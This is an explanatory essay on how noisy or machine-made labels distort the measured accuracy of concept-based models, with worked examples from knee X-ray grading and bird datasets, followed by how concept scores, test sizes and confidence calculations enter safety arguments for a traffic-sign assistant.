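*Assessment of validity, reliability, and feasibility of OMERACT ultrasound knee osteoarthritis scores* gives the full counts for two observers who graded 30 patients. They used ultrasound rather than X-rays, but the counts show how such disagreements arise. For bone spurs on the inner side of the knee:

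| | Second observer: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer: 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First observer: 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| First observer: 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| First observer: 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

They agree on 21 of the 30 patients, or 70%. They would agree on 28% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.58.

If a developer reduces the grades to "absent" (0) and "present" (1 to 3), agreement rises to 27 of 30, or 90%, but kappa falls to 0.52. Nearly every patient has spurs, so the observers would often agree by chance. At least one observer recorded "absent" for five patients, but both did so for only two. High overall agreement can occur alongside poor agreement on the rarer answer.

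Agreement also varies between findings. *Semi-quantitative weight-bearing assessment of knee osteoarthritis* reports a weighted kappa of 0.84 for both joint space narrowing and bone spurs on CT scans of the inner side of the knee, but 0.69 for sclerosis. When one reader scored the same scans twice, the kappa for sclerosis was only 0.61. A model's sclerosis score on such labels would partly measure how well the model matched a particular reader's scoring on a particular day.

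*The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reports that two radiologists in a Korean national survey reached weighted kappas of 0.65 to 0.84 over four years for the overall grade on X-rays. When they differed by one grade, the survey recorded the higher one, so a model that correctly gave the lower grade would be marked wrong. Training helps, since readers who had practised on films from the Osteoarthritis Initiative reached 0.82 in *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, though each check of their agreement used only ten of those films.

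*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading of knee X-rays as poorly reproducible, which is harsher than most of these figures suggest. Its system measures narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis separately before computing the grade. Narrowing has the most influence on the grade and sclerosis has little. If the same is true of other graders, wrong sclerosis labels have little effect on the grade, but they still make the concept score for sclerosis unreliable.

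### A perfect model with 28% recall

Suppose a model detects two findings without error in 1,000 X-rays. One finding is present in 500 of them and the other in 20. The readers who labelled the test images are wrong 5% of the time, whether the finding is present or absent.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that show it | 500 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled "present" | 475 | 19 |
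| Wrongly labelled "present" | 25 | 49 |
| Measured recall | 475 / 500 = 95% | 19 / 68 = 28% |
| Measured precision | 475 / 500 = 95% | 19 / 20 = 95% |

The model appears to miss nearly three quarters of the rare findings, although it misses none. The 49 false labels come from the 980 X-rays without the finding, and they outnumber the 19 correct ones. If a share π of the X-rays shows the finding and the readers have an error rate e, a perfect model's measured recall is

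π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e)

which falls towards zero as the finding becomes rarer.

Errors in only one direction have a different effect. If readers overlook 20% of the findings but never report one that is absent, a perfect model will have a measured recall of 100% and a measured precision of 80%, however rare the finding is. Recording unread findings as zeros, as in the knee data, can lower measured precision in the same way.

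If three readers with independent errors vote on each X-ray, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.7% and the measured recall for the rare finding rises from 28% to 74%. Real readers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so the improvement would be smaller. Lai and colleagues used a similar procedure for their ultrasound images, in which two readers labelled every image without knowing the diagnosis or the model's output, and a more experienced reader settled each disagreement.

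Testers can save work by rechecking only the images on which the model and the label disagree. In the example, this means 50 X-rays for the rare finding. However, this method favours the model, because it never corrects a wrong label that matches the model's output. Testers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the images on which the model and the label agree.

Rare findings also cause problems in training. Koh and colleagues left out eight findings, including bone cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. The model had too few examples to learn from, and including these findings made the grade less accurate. The finished model has no output for cysts, so nobody can test whether it detects them.

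### Training on wrong labels

To find out how wrong labels affect the model itself, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random before training. They used the collection of 200 bird species on which Koh and colleagues had also tested their method, and an animal dataset. The table shows the results for birds:

| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting every concept |
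|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model still gets 85% of the concepts right but almost none of the species. Average concept accuracy stays high because most concepts are absent from most birds. Correcting concepts by hand cannot fully repair such a model (last column), because the label predictor has also learned from the wrong values.

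The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. Their average accuracy was 39.6%, worse than random guessing, while the other concepts stayed at 98.6%. Park and colleagues selected these concepts by how much their accuracy had fallen, which exaggerates the contrast. But for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all in this group.

The team suspects that flipped labels affect rare concepts most. If 10% of the images contain a concept and 40% of the labels are flipped, 42% of the images are labeled "present", and only one in seven of those labels is right.

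The effect also depends on the task. On the animal dataset, flipping 20% of the labels lowered final-label accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%. Random flips are an imperfect model of human error, because readers disagree mostly about borderline cases, and a reader who consistently overlooks faint bone spurs trains the model to miss them too.

Park and colleagues reduced the damage with a training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. With 20% of the labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a preference-based training loss held up better than the standard one when 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped. These methods reduce the effect of wrong labels on the model, but testing it still requires correct labels.

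### Labels that describe the species, not the photograph

The bird labels contained errors before anyone flipped them. A single crowdworker had annotated each photograph, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it, including those in which the wings were out of view.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these species-level labels with the original annotations. The two sets of labels agreed on only about 82% of the image-concept pairs, and on about 84% when the annotator was certain.

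This changes what the 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported for birds means. A model that judged each photograph as the crowdworkers did would get about 18% of the species-level labels wrong. To do much better, a model has to recognise the species and output its typical features, whether or not they are visible. Part of the 18% comes from the crowdworkers' mistakes, so it is only a rough estimate of the error for a model that looks at each feature.

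Other tests gave similar results. When Saralajew and colleagues limited models to small patches of the image, the concept scores for bodies, wings and tails often relied on the bird's head. In another widely used type of concept model, the score for a body part barely changed when the team covered that part.

### Labels made by another model

Annotation by experts is expensive, so some developers ask a vision-language model which concepts an image contains. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three such models with human or other reference labels. Each cell gives precision and then recall, averaged over the concepts:

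| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

The shapes look easiest to a person but gave the worst results, perhaps because such drawings are unlike the photographs the models learned from. A developer therefore cannot predict how good machine-made labels will be from how hard the task looks. These models are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

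The 97% for birds is surprisingly high. The 112 bird concepts appear to be the species-level set, and people judging single photographs agreed with those labels only about 82% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but a developer should find out how a labeller matched these labels so closely before relying on it.

Models trained on machine-made labels often performed the task well even though they predicted the concepts poorly. On the celebrity faces, where the task was to predict gender, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on human labels. Its concept AUC was 0.41, compared with 0.75. Debole and colleagues attribute the low concept scores to poor annotations. Random annotation errors would normally push an AUC towards 0.5 rather than below it, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact values.

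Machine-made labels are an even bigger problem in testing. Suppose 100 X-rays show a bone spur, and the labelling model finds 70 of them with no false alarms. A grader trained on its labels learns to find the same 70. Tested against those labels, the grader scores 100% recall and 100% precision, although it misses 30 spurs. A better grader that finds 95 spurs, including the same 70, also scores 100% recall but only 70/95 = 74% precision, so the test ranks it below the worse grader.

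Using several models does not solve this problem if they make the same mistakes. *PriCBMs* (2026), which deals with private content in images, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 rate concepts on a five-point scale and averaged their scores. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model, but if all three misread the same kind of image, the error remains.

A developer can still use machine-made labels to train a model or to find images worth checking. For the test, people should label a random sample that includes images the labelling model marked as negative, because any cases it missed will be among them.

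### Explanations in the safety case for a ventilator model

A reliable concept score would still be only one item of evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) works out where such evidence belongs in a medical safety argument. The paper's model predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can force doctors to reinsert it urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

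The inputs are measurements and patient details such as heart rate and age, so the team needed no concept labels. They chose a neural network with an AUC of 0.923 over logistic regression, which is easier to interpret but reached only 0.827. They then used three methods to explain the network.

The argument, in Goal Structuring Notation, starts from the claim that the model meets its safety requirement for timely removal of the tube. It splits this claim by stage of development, and explanation evidence supports three of the claims lower down:

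| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Training examples with the most influence on a prediction | Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who needed the tube again within 48 hours |
| The model is robust | Changed inputs that reverse a prediction | For one patient, the smallest change found involved five of 25 inputs |
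| The model relies on clinically valid factors | Ranking of inputs by importance | Sedation level and oxygen supply came first; age, gender and ethnicity had little influence |

The result in the first row concerns label errors. If doctors removed a tube too early, the record may wrongly suggest that the patient was ready. The team left such patients out of the training data, partly because two versions of the model disagreed about a single test patient, which is little evidence for a general rule.

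The ranking of inputs is the closest counterpart to a concept test. Clinicians compared it with published criteria for taking patients off ventilators and found that it matched them well. The argument includes a separate claim that the ranking method is suitable, so a reviewer can accept the clinical comparison and still reject the method.

Jia and colleagues consider this evidence valuable because it lets clinicians apply their judgement to a network they cannot read directly, but they give several reasons why it is not sufficient. An explanation added after training never matches the network completely, and researchers have no agreed way to measure its quality. It also only describes what the model does, and clinicians must still judge whether the model should do it. The safety case still needs evidence about the training data, the software and the model's performance, and often a clinical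 trial. The argument is also unfinished, and the team says that testing robustness on one patient is not enough.

For images, they expect concept-based methods to be more useful than heat maps, with clinicians defining the concepts in advance. The clinicians would also have to agree on which images show each concept, and they often disagree about findings such as sclerosis.

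## How concept scores enter a safety case

Jia and colleagues wrote their argument for a single ventilator model. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, propose a general argument for components trained on labelled examples, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues used it for their traffic-sign classifier. Its top claim, G1, is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined context. Five claims support G1:

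| Claim | What the developer has to show | Concept evidence proposed for the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| G2, specification | The requirements and the description of possible inputs are complete enough | A description of every sign type in concepts |
| G3, data | The training and test data are suitable and their labels accurate | None |
| G4, design | This type of model can meet the requirements, and safeguards limit its remaining errors | A readable concept layer, and rules such as "one shape" |
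| G5, performance | The model meets each requirement | Recall requirements for single concepts |
| G6, operation | The system detects and handles new problems in use | The same rules, used as a monitor |

The missing entry for G3 matters because concept scores are only as reliable as their labels, and the concept model needs 43 more labels per image than a plain classifier. Concepts could also support G3, because a developer who knows which concepts each image contains can look for combinations missing from the data. Costa de Araujo and colleagues mention this use but do not try it.

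Under G4, the concept layer counts in the classifier's favor because engineers can read it. But the model with this layer makes nearly three times as many errors as the plain network, which weakens the claim that this type of model can meet the requirements. Burton and Herd also expect evidence of which errors a safeguard catches and what proportion it catches. The only such evidence for the rules is that they flagged one priority-road sign, and the missed roadwork sign broke none of them.

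Developers can address an incomplete specification by simplifying the requirement instead of adding concepts. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. The construction-zone assistant could similarly prompt the driver at any warning triangle whose symbol it cannot recognize. This would cause some unnecessary prompts, but it would make the assistant less dependent on the symbol, which is the hardest of the four roadwork concepts to detect.

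### Deriving a requirement for a red border

A recall threshold for red borders has to follow from some limit on harm. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard, covers hazards from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken. As Burton and Herd describe it, developers must set acceptance criteria for each safety goal, for example an acceptable accident rate, and refine them for subsystems such as perception. According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, who wrote before its publication, ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that an AI function meets its allocated requirements with sufficient confidence. The developer still has to derive the required border recall from the acceptable accident rate.

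AMLAS, the assurance method by Hawkins and colleagues, provides a procedure for this in the second of its six stages. (A journal article by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, followed in 2025.) The developer must turn the component's requirements into measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model can meet a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. They also want the measures to reflect harm, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph. Experts then review the model's requirements, or simulate a system that meets them, to check that the requirements serve their purpose.

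AMLAS accepts properties such as interpretability as safety requirements only if the developer can link them to a safety outcome. For the red border, this link is indirect. The car acts only on the label, so a missed border does no immediate harm unless it changes the label, and the recall requirement for the label already covers that case. A developer would require border recall because they expect a model that detects the sign's features to also recognise the sign in untested conditions.

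This expectation is plausible but unproven. In Bortolotti and colleagues' simulated road scenes, the model with the best concept score did worst when the rules changed. A developer can test the expectation by training several models without one condition, such as low sun, and checking whether those with higher concept recall lose less label recall in that condition. If they do not, there is little reason to include the border requirement in the safety case.

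In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) derive requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met, and apply them to a driverless regional train. They caution that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how the component's score affects the whole system. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together and record why they consider it adequate.

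### The roadwork argument, box by box

With a concept bottleneck model, an engineer can argue from "roadwork signs are detected" down to concept results. In Goal Structuring Notation, the boxes could be:

- Goal A: The assistant recognises roadwork signs on motorways in daylight.
- Goal B: The classifier outputs "roadwork" for at least 99% of roadwork signs.
- Goal C: All 43 concept outputs are right for at least 99% of roadwork signs.
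- Goal D: The label predictor outputs "roadwork" when it receives the 43 correct values.
- Goal E: The model rarely misses white, red border, triangle or construction site in a roadwork sign.
- Goal F: The model rarely detects any of the other 39 concepts in a roadwork sign.
- Solution 1: The label predictor's output for the roadwork row of the concept table.
- Solution 2: Concept results for roadwork signs that the developers kept out of training.

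B supports A, C and D together support B, and E and F together support C. Solution 1 supports D, and Solution 2 supports E and F.

Safety engineers call an objection to such an argument a defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, define it as any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. In their example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Each step of the roadwork argument has at least one:

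| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| B to A | Unless another component fails to find the sign in the street scene |
| C and D to B | Unless the version in the car computes different values from the tested one |
| E and F to C | Unless the errors on single concepts add up to more than 1% |
| Solution 1 to D | Unless someone retrains the label predictor after the check |
| Solution 2 to E and F | Unless the test signs are too few, or differ from those on the road |

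The step from C and D to B, which would not be possible with a plain network, is unusually strong because the label predictor receives only the 43 values.

However, this argument does not show that the "triangle" output depends on the triangle. A concept predictor that used a shortcut to recognise whole signs could still satisfy Goal C. The argument needs a further claim that each output responds to its own feature, supported by evidence from altered or foreign signs.

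This claim belongs beside the arrow from Solution 2 because it concerns how far the test results apply to other signs. Burton and Herd use an existing extension of the notation for this purpose, in which a marked point on an arrow leads to a separate argument about confidence in the context, the evidence or the reasoning. A reviewer can then accept the measured concept scores but reject the inference that they apply to signs on the road.

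In the fifth stage of AMLAS, which covers testing, Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, using data that the development team has not seen, and a log of how the team kept that data separate. The German traffic-sign images cannot serve as unseen data because anyone can download them. A developer could use them for training and early tests, but would need newly collected images for verification.

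Engineers also need a record of the objections, including those they have answered. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 items to document, including who raised an objection, where it applies, how severe it is, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should trigger a new review. For the "triangle" objection, a suitable trigger would be selling the car in a country with different warning signs. The researchers have tried the format on two case studies but not yet with users.

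### How many signs the concept claims need

The objection to the step from E and F to C is that errors on individual concepts can add up. A recall of 99% for each of the four concepts guarantees only that all four are detected in at least 96% of roadwork signs. If each of the 39 absent concepts also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, up to 3.9% of roadwork signs could have at least one false alarm, so the guarantee that all 43 outputs are correct falls to 92.1%.

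To guarantee 99% for the four concepts together, the developer can allow a miss rate of 0.25% for each. The number of test signs this requires follows from the chance of a lucky result. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent signs is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance may be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

| Claim | Signs needed, without a single miss |
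|---|---|
| The label is right for 99% of roadwork signs | 299 |
| All 43 concepts are right for 99%, counted sign by sign | 299 |
| The model finds one particular concept in 99.75% | 1,197 |
| The same, with half of the 1% reserved for false detections (99.875%) | 2,396 |

The second row shows how to avoid most of this burden. The tester counts a sign as a success only if all 43 outputs are right, and so tests Goal C directly. The scores for individual concepts still help to find the cause of a failure, but they are no longer needed as separate proof. The six requirements of Costa de Araujo and colleagues include no such joint count.

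A single miss raises the required test size from 299 signs to 473. A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. A classifier that recognises 99.9% of roadwork signs has a 74% chance of classifying 299 signs without a miss. A concept output with the same accuracy has a 30% chance of passing a test of 1,197 signs. If misses are independent across the four concepts, the chance that all four pass is below 1%. A developer who expects a few misses therefore has to plan for a larger test from the start.

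### Thirty photographs of one sign

The formula assumes independent signs, but the German dataset contains 30 images of each physical sign. With no misses in 60 images, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9% if each image counts as a trial. Those 60 images show only two signs, however, and counting each sign as one trial raises the limit to 78%. For a class with 480 test images of 16 signs, counting signs instead of images raises the limit from 0.6% to 17%.

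The correct limit lies somewhere between these extremes, depending on how strongly errors on the same sign go together. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two images of one sign, the images are worth about

n / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 480 images are worth about 49, and the limit is about 6%. A concept without any misses provides no data from which to estimate ρ, so a cautious tester would count signs.

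Counting signs also suits the construction-zone assistant better, because it has several frames in which to recognise each sign. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate on each frame, in a system that takes the majority result over a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, this would raise accuracy to 94%. If anything that spoils one frame, such as a shadow or a branch, always spoils all five, accuracy stays at 80%. The tester should therefore run the whole procedure on each sign and count the final result.

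### Borrowing signs from other classes

Single-concept tests have a statistical advantage over label tests because they can use images from several classes. Only roadwork signs can show whether the model recognises the roadwork class, but 28 of the 43 classes have a red border. If the model detects the border equally well on all 28, the developer can pool their images and reach 1,197 images far more easily.

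Pooling classes can hide a weakness in the class that matters. Suppose each of the 28 classes has 300 independent signs, 8,400 in total, and the model misses the border on 12 roadwork signs and no others. The pooled recall is 99.86%, which is enough to establish recall of at least 99.75% at 95% confidence, but recall on roadwork signs is only 96%. A developer who pools classes has to report the misses for each class and explain why detection should be equally good in all of them.

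The construction-site symbol cannot benefit from pooling because it appears on no other sign. The developer can compensate by dividing the permitted 1% unequally. If the symbol gets 0.7% and the other three concepts get 0.1% each, the symbol needs 427 roadwork signs without a miss, instead of 1,197. The other three need 2,995 signs each, which can come from many classes and can overlap. Even with pooling, the concept route still needs more roadwork signs than the 299 required to test the label directly.

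### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some researchers want to express how well the evidence supports a claim as a set of numbers. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use Subjective Logic, which extends probability with an explicit share for what nobody knows. From r hits and s misses, they calculate:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
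- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations increase. In the example, a traffic-cone detector for a construction-zone assistant found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The detector has no concept outputs, but the same formulas apply to the hits and misses of a single concept.

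The tiny uncertainty reflects only the number of cones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add more uncertainty, for example to account for limited knowledge of the dataset's quality, but they give no rule for how much to add. Burton and Herd explain the problem with a four-level scale. The first two levels concern random variation and statistical confidence, where more data can reduce the uncertainty. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the situation well enough to judge. Testing the detector in good weather provides little evidence of how it will perform in snow, however many cones it finds.

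The formula measures belief that the detector will find a given cone, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the model meets its requirement. The cone results put the detector's recall at roughly 95% to 96.5%, which practically rules out 99%. A developer who needed 99% recall would still calculate a belief of 0.956, so a claim about meeting a threshold needs a different calculation.

The two numbers can differ widely for a rare concept. If a model finds a symbol in 60 of 60 independent signs, belief is 0.97. But if every recall value was equally likely before the test, the probability that recall exceeds 99% is only 46%, and this is the relevant number for a requirement of 99%.

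### Five scores from the same photographs

A safety case may cite recall for the label and for four concepts as five pieces of evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as independent only if it comes from distinct bodies of information. It acknowledges that developers often violate this condition by taking several measures from the same dataset or model. The five recall scores fail the condition because they share a dataset and a model, and in a bottleneck model the label is also a function of the concepts.

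Suppose the model gets all five concepts right on 299 signs. If a developer adds the results together to support one claim, they count as 1,495 observations, and uncertainty falls from 0.0066 to 0.0013 even though no photographs were added. The five scores also share any gaps in the photographs, so if none of the signs was wet, none of the scores covers rain. Herd and colleagues recommend adding evidence only when it is independent and averaging it otherwise, which would keep the uncertainty in this example at 0.0066.

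Assuming independence does less harm when several different claims must all hold, as in Goal E. Multiplying four recalls of 99% gives 96.06%, and the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is 96%.

Confidence also falls with each step of an argument. In a worked example, Herd and colleagues assign full belief to every item of evidence and a belief of 0.95 to each step, which gives a belief of 0.86 in the top claim. In the roadwork argument, the step from C and D to B deserves almost full belief because it follows from how the model works. The step from the test signs to the road depends on judgement, so new evidence helps most there. Results from another country's signs, or from signs with a repainted centre, would help more than calculating a sixth score on the same images.

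### Updating the safety case on the road

Herd and Heinemann designed their method mainly to revise belief while the system is in use. They adopt safety performance indicators from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. A frame violates the cone detector's threshold if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The monitor evaluates ten frames at a time.

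Adding such results to the design-time counts would barely change belief. If three of ten frames violate the threshold, belief falls only from 0.9558 to 0.9547, because there are just ten new observations and 2,440 old ones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add an immediate penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the ten frames, which here is 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty moves exactly this share, belief falls to about 0.72. In their simulation, belief dropped after a violation and recovered slowly.

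The penalty is designed to produce a quick reaction, so the result is no longer an ordinary statistical estimate. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although they often show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption.

A more basic flaw is that the monitor counts a frame without cones as a success. A long drive on an empty road would therefore raise belief in the detector's ability to find cones. The monitor should skip such frames, just as a test of the body-part rule should skip images without people.

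The monitor also needs the cones' true positions, which are available in a simulator but not on the road. Rules about concepts avoid this problem because they need only the model's output. For the roadwork sign, an indicator could be the share of detected signs for which the model reports an upward triangle but no symbol. If upward and downward triangles are separate concepts, as in Heidemann's classifier, each such case points to an error, and a rising share would be a warning to the developer that the model is missing symbols.
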